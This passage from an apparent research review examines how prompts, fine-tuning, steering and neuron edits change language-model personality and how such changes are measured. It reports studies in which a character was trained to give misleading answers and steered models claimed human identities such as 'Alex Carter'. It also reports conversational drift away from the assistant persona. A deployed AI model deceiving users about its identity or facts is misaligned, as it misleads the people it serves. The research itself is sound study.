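A fresh context restores the default profile, but none of these experiments tested what happens when a developer deletes the personality description and keeps the replies. The results still suggest that some of the induced personality would remain. In Sandhan and colleagues' work, false answers changed later answers without a description, and Llama 2 picked up its partner's instructions from the partner's replies alone.

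To test directly whether the description or the model's own replies maintain an induced personality, researchers could induce one for ten turns, delete the description, and give the questionnaire after each further turn. In a control conversation, they could keep the description but replace the replies with neutral ones. If the scores stayed near the target without the description but fell without the original replies, the replies would be mainly responsible for maintaining the personality. The researchers would also need to rate the conversations, because Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that self-reports can stay the same while the personality becomes less visible in the model's behaviour.

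### Measuring traits from internal signals

Ma and colleagues propose to reduce the noise by relying less on the wording of the answers. Their method, Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), builds on persona vectors, the differences between a model's average internal signals with and without a trait. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions under prompts that ask for a high level of the trait, a low level and neither.
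2. Another language model rates the high and low answers from 0 to 100.
3. The researchers calculate how far the neutral signals lie along the line from the low signals to the high ones.
4. They take the score at the same position between the low and high ratings.

In an invented example with two-number signals, low anxiety is (1.0, 0.5), high anxiety is (2.0, 0.5) and neutral is (1.3, 0.9). The neutral signals lie 0.3 of the way from low to high, and the method ignores the difference in the second number. If the low answers are rated 10 and the high ones 90, the model's neuroticism is 10 + 0.3 × 80 = 34.

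The table shows the spread of Qwen 2.5 7B's scores across ten versions of each test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Rated free answers | PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 6.4 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 7.2 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Extraversion | 10.5 | 12.8 | 15.3 | 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 5.9 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Neuroticism | 18.1 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 0.8 |

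PVNI clearly reduced the noise for most traits, but for agreeableness it was hardly less noisy than rated free answers. The comparison isn't fully equal, because Ma and colleagues reworded the same items for the questionnaires but used different questions about the same trait for PVNI and the free answers. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, mostly in single exchanges. PVNI also needs access to internal signals that companies usually don't expose.

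A steadier score also isn't necessarily more accurate. Llama 3 8B scored 62.5 for conscientiousness on the short questionnaire, 77.7 on the long one, 97.7 from rated free answers and 86.6 from PVNI. These differences are much larger than PVNI's spread of 0.5, so at least some of the methods must be measuring different things. To be useful for studying induced personality, a method also has to detect real changes. If PVNI cut the spread by 90% but also cut the measured effect of a description by 90%, the shift-to-spread ratio would not improve.

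## Changing the context compared with changing the weights

A personality description affects only the conversations that contain it, because it doesn't change the model's weights. Researchers can also change the weights, or change the model's internal signals while it runs. If those methods shifted personality much more than text does, text could not change part of the default profile. In most direct comparisons, the differences are small, and text sometimes produces the larger shift.

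### How fine-tuning and steering work

Fine-tuning is further training on a small, chosen set of texts. To make a model more anxious, a researcher would take three steps:

1. Collect replies written in an anxious style.
2. Have the model predict each reply token by token, and record how much probability it gives to the correct token.
3. Adjust the weights slightly so that the correct tokens become more likely, and repeat this over the whole set.

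A variant called direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies, and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other one.

Many researchers use LoRA, a method that needs less computing power. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. An adapter of rank 64 adds about 524,000 weights to a block of 16.8 million (4,096 by 4,096), an increase of about 3%. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

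In activation steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a persona vector to the model's internal signals while it writes, without changing the weights or the context. In the earlier two-number example, the vector for anxiety was (1.0, 0). Adding half of it to a calm signal of (1.0, 0.5) gives (1.5, 0.5), which is halfway to the anxious average. The effect stops when the researcher stops adding the vector.

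### Three methods on two small models

*Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods on Gemma 2 2B, but only context and fine-tuning on Llama 3 8B. The context contained examples of all five traits, followed by an instruction to adopt one of them "strongly and clearly". A classifier, a program trained to recognise traits in text, scored the models' replies from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each method raised the score for the requested trait.

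| Trait | Gemma, context | Gemma, fine-tuning | Gemma, steering | Llama, context | Llama, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Extraversion | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Agreeableness | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Neuroticism | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

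Fine-tuning had the highest average on both models only because of agreeableness. On the other four traits, context averaged 0.73 on both models, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for fine-tuning. Openness moved little under any method, probably because the models' ordinary replies already scored high on it.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that text can't change small models. Gemma 2 2B has fewer weights than any of the 12 models that La Cava and Tagarelli tested. But the results don't contradict Pan and Zeng's conclusion, which was about models without enough instruction tuning. Both models here are instruction-tuned. The results also concern the manner of the replies, not questionnaire answers. The prompt both named the trait and gave examples, so it's unclear how much the examples contributed.

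The agreeableness scores raise a doubt about the classifier. A rise of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 means Gemma's starting score was at most 0.03, which is strange for a polite assistant. The classifier and the fine-tuning data come from the same earlier project, so the classifier may be detecting the style of that project's "agreeable" answers. That would favour fine-tuning, which trained the model on those answers.

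Handa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning produces the strongest personality but somewhat reduces the model's abilities. Their results don't consistently show a larger loss from fine-tuning than from context. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Gemma lost an average of 7 percentage points under both methods, and Llama lost 2 points or less under either. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, Gemma did worse with fine-tuning than with context, but Llama did better. That test had only 53 tasks, and Handa and colleagues ran each test once. Steering was clearly the most damaging method. It lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 26 points on average, and by 45 when Gemma was steered towards agreeableness.

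### Descriptions against training

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Extroversion or Introversion?*, compared descriptions with several kinds of training on models from 2023. They used a 200-item MBTI test and counted a type as successful if all four of its letters moved in the right direction and passed the midpoint. The table shows how many of the 16 types succeeded.

| Method | Llama 2 Chat 13B | Qwen Chat 7B |
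|---|---|---|
| Description in the system prompt | 14 | 0 |
| Description in the user's message | 14 | 12 |
| Fine-tuning | 16 | 15 |
| Fine-tuning and system prompt | 16 | 14 |
| Fine-tuning and user's message | 15 | 16 |

Fine-tuning succeeded more often than either kind of description, but descriptions could produce larger shifts. When the researchers requested one trait at a time, descriptions in the user's message raised that trait's share of the score by about 22 percentage points on both models, while fine-tuning raised it by 15 points on Llama 2 and 12 on Qwen. Fine-tuning could succeed more often with smaller shifts because a small shift counted as a success if it crossed the midpoint.

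Qwen's results also help explain the earlier reports of resistance. Qwen reached none of the 16 types when the description was in the system prompt, but reached 12 when it was in the user's message. A researcher who tried only system prompts, as La Cava and Tagarelli did, could have concluded that Qwen's personality was fixed.

Training doesn't always change a model's personality profile much. Chen and colleagues continued the first stage of training with 80,000 texts per trait, written by people who had given their MBTI types, and this barely changed the models' profiles. Pan and Zeng had a similar result when they trained Bloom on Wikipedia. Changing a model's weights can therefore affect its profile less than putting a short description in its context.

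In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested newer models, the 8B and 70B instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (2024). To base their training data on how real people write, they first trained models on about 846,000 Facebook posts labelled with their writers' Big Five scores, then used those models to guide the writing of 100,000 short dialogues. The table shows average scores on two Big Five questionnaires when the researchers requested high and low levels of each trait.

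| Model and questionnaire | Instruction, high / low | Fine-tuning, high / low | DPO, high / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Big Five Inventory | 4.7 / 2.0 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 4.6 / 1.6 |
| 8B, IPIP-NEO | 4.5 / 2.1 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 4.7 / 2.3 |
| 70B, Big Five Inventory | 5.0 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 5.0 / 1.4 |
| 70B, IPIP-NEO | 4.9 / 1.4 | 4.9 / 1.2 | 4.9 / 1.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training outperforms prompting, but the largest advantage in these averages is 0.4 points. During the test, they also told the trained models which trait and level to show. The comparison is therefore between an instruction alone and an instruction plus training, so it doesn't show what profiles the trained models had without an instruction.

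One result suggests that relying on a single questionnaire is risky. When the researchers asked the DPO-trained 8B model for low neuroticism, it scored 1.1 on the Big Five Inventory but 3.7 on the IPIP-NEO, where its default was 3.0. On the IPIP-NEO, training and the instruction together had therefore raised its neuroticism score instead of lowering it.

Li and colleagues also gave the models ten example dialogues. These changed the 70B model's answers, though less than an instruction did. After reading the examples, the 8B model followed instructions too poorly for the researchers to extract meaningful answers, so they left it out. Handa and colleagues used examples successfully on the same 8B model, but they named the trait in the prompt and scored free text rather than questionnaire answers. The 8B model may therefore have picked up the personality from Li and colleagues' dialogues and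 failed only to answer the questionnaire in the required format.

Ordinary fine-tuning on these dialogues did not harm the 70B model's reasoning, but its scores after DPO were below the default. Its average over several tests was 54.5% by default, about 50% with an instruction alone, and about 59% to 60% after ordinary fine-tuning with an instruction. After DPO with an instruction, the average was 48% for high trait levels and 53% for low ones. How personality training affects reasoning thus depends on the training method, and probably on the data too.

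### Steadier answers without the right profile

A trained model might at least give more consistent answers. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, tested this with 2,467 personal essays, each labelled high or low on each of the five traits. They fine-tuned several models, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-3.5, and compared the models' questionnaire answers under three prompt formats. Fine-tuning reduced the variance of the answers by about 15% to 33%.

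This may not be an improvement. The researchers calculated the variance over 32 requested profiles, one for every combination of high and low traits. A model that followed the requests would give very different answers for opposite profiles. If the calculation pooled those answers, a model that had become less responsive to the requests would also look steadier.

The fine-tuned models rarely produced the requested profiles. A match required all five traits to be on the correct side, so guessing would produce one match in 32 on average. The best result was three matches, which the untrained Gemma 7B also achieved. Its count fell to two after fine-tuning on the essays and to one after training on preferences between essays. Random guessing would give three or more matches about 8% of the time, and the researchers tried around 30 combinations of model and training, so a few such results would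 be expected by chance.

Matching all five traits is a strict test. A model that got each trait right 80% of the time, independently, would match only about a third of the profiles (0.8⁵ is 0.33). But three matches in 32 correspond to only about 62% per trait, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Rajput and colleagues think the essays contain too few clues about personality. That can't fully explain the failure, because the untrained models also failed, even though the test prompt stated the requested profile. Serapio-García and colleagues also found that some small models couldn't set all five traits at once, while the best large ones could. The essays may have been poor training material for models that already did poorly at the task.

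### Whether a trained character survives pressure

To test how well an induced personality holds, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen one personality type through a system prompt or fine-tuning, then asked for the opposite type in the user's message. The request succeeded for 10 of 16 types after a system prompt, but for none after fine-tuning. For single traits, it succeeded for seven of eight after a system prompt, four of eight after fine-tuning, and one of eight after both together.

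The comparison for whole types is not a fair test of descriptions, because Qwen's system prompt had not produced a single correct type, which left little induced personality for the opposite request to overcome. The fine-tuning result is still informative. The same user-message method reached 12 types in the original model and none in the fine-tuned ones, so training can create the kind of resistance that earlier researchers thought they had found in default profiles.

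In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights to have one of 11 characters, such as sarcastic, loving or remorseful. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each character. A larger model answered questions while following the statements, and the researchers used DPO to make the small model favour those answers over its own. The small model then wrote descriptions of itself and held conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it further on both.

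Researchers tested the characters by adding instructions, such as one to ignore role-play and respond as the model's "real identity". Models given a character only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. The trained characters were more robust on average. Steering was fairly robust in two of the models but unreliable in the third.

However, a model with a sarcastic system prompt can obey the added instructions by dropping the sarcasm, while a model trained to be sarcastic may have no role to drop, because sarcasm is now its default. Its continued sarcasm is good evidence that training changed the default, but weak evidence that the new character would persist if a prompt described a different one. Chen and colleagues' opposite requests test this better.

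Text in the context can still weaken a trained character. Maiya and colleagues began some conversations with a reply from the original assistant, then asked the trained model to say more. Models that had been through only the DPO stage sometimes returned to the assistant's manner. Further training on self-descriptions and conversations made this less common.

The training also changed choices that don't depend on self-description. The researchers asked each model to adopt one of two traits without naming it, and another model judged from the reply which trait had been picked. They used many such choices to rank about 150 traits for each model. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three had learned the loving character, so their defaults had become much more alike.

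Maiya and colleagues report almost no loss of ability, except with a deliberately harmful character trained to give misleading answers. But their figures include at least one other loss. Qwen 2.5 7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 47% or 48% with two benign characters. Its score on a test of common-sense reasoning rose by more than 10 points with the same characters.

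### How firmly a model is held to its default

If training can create a firmly held character, the standard assistant might be one. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average internal signals for each role. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant, which gave a direction in the model's signals that indicates how assistant-like a reply is.

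The default assistant was very close to one end of the main dimension on which the roles differed, near roles such as reviewer and analyst. On the other dimensions, it was nearer the middle. When the researchers steered the models away from the assistant end, they took on other identities more readily. When asked to be a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name, but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

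The direction also affects models without instruction tuning. Steering two base models towards its assistant end made them describe themselves more often as people in supportive jobs, such as therapists and consultants. This fits Marks and colleagues' account of where the Assistant character comes from.

Lu and colleagues tested whether models stay near the default by having other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed in the assistant's range when they helped with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, even though nobody had asked them to adopt another character.

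The latest message mattered more than the model's previous position. The content of a user's message alone predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The model seems to react to each message more than it gradually loses its character. A practical question might therefore bring it back to its earlier position quickly, although the latest message also reflects the conversation before it. Inserting a coding question into a philosophical conversation would test this.

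Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant character. The evidence supports this for the models' internal signals, but these are an incomplete guide to personality. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, so the distance alone doesn't show what the new character is like. Some of the change in the signals may also come from the subject being discussed, because a good reply about grief differs from a good reply about code even if the same person writes both.

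The same direction can make a model's default more stable. Lu and colleagues set a minimum for how assistant-like the signals could be, and raised any lower signal to that minimum. If the minimum were 5 and a signal measured 2, the program would add 3 in the assistant direction, but leave a signal of 6 alone. They report that this stabilised the models' behaviour in conversations that had caused drift, with little effect on four tests of ability.

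### Changing individual neurons

Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, intervened at a finer scale. A neuron here is a small unit inside the model that produces one number for each token, and it counts as active when that number is above zero. The method has three steps:

1. The model answers questions about everyday situations with a description of someone high in a trait, and again with a description of someone low in it.
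2. The researchers compare how often each neuron is active under the two descriptions, and select those that differ by more than 10 percentage points.
3. To raise the trait, they increase the values of the neurons linked to its high end and switch off those linked to its low end. To lower it, they do the reverse.

For example, a neuron that is active for 40% of tokens in outgoing replies and 25% in shy ones would count as an extraversion neuron. The researchers selected around 20,000 neurons in Llama 3 8B. They report that the method performed about as well as fine-tuning, which they regarded as the upper limit for its performance.

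The method finds these neurons by first giving the model a personality through text. Lu and colleagues found their direction similarly, by asking models to play roles. Prompted models also wrote the fine-tuning data for Chen and colleagues and the first set of training replies for Maiya and colleagues. These methods rely on descriptions affecting what models write, so their success is further evidence that text can change a model's manner.

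### Which claims each method refutes

The table shows which of the five meanings of "immutable" each method can refute.

| What changes the profile | What stays the same | Claim it can refute |
|---|---|---|
| A description or examples in the context | The weights | Fixity, and resistance if the scores reach the target |
| An ordinary conversation | The weights | Stability |
| Steering or changing neurons | The weights and the context | None of the five directly |
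| Fine-tuning | The original weights, if the researcher uses a separate adapter | Permanence, if the default changes without a description |

Steering doesn't refute any of the five, because they concern context and training, but it does help in interpreting resistance. If steering makes a model disagreeable when a description did not, the model can write as a disagreeable character, and the description failed for some other reason.

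Maiya and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model's personality isn't permanent, because their models kept the new characters without a system prompt. The evidence from Li and colleagues and from Rajput and colleagues is weaker, because both groups named the requested personality during the test. None of these methods refutes the claim that a model returns to its default personality, since text loses its effect in a new conversation and fine-tuning changes the default itself. A personality can also be easy to change by retraining but hard to change through text, as it was in Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen models.
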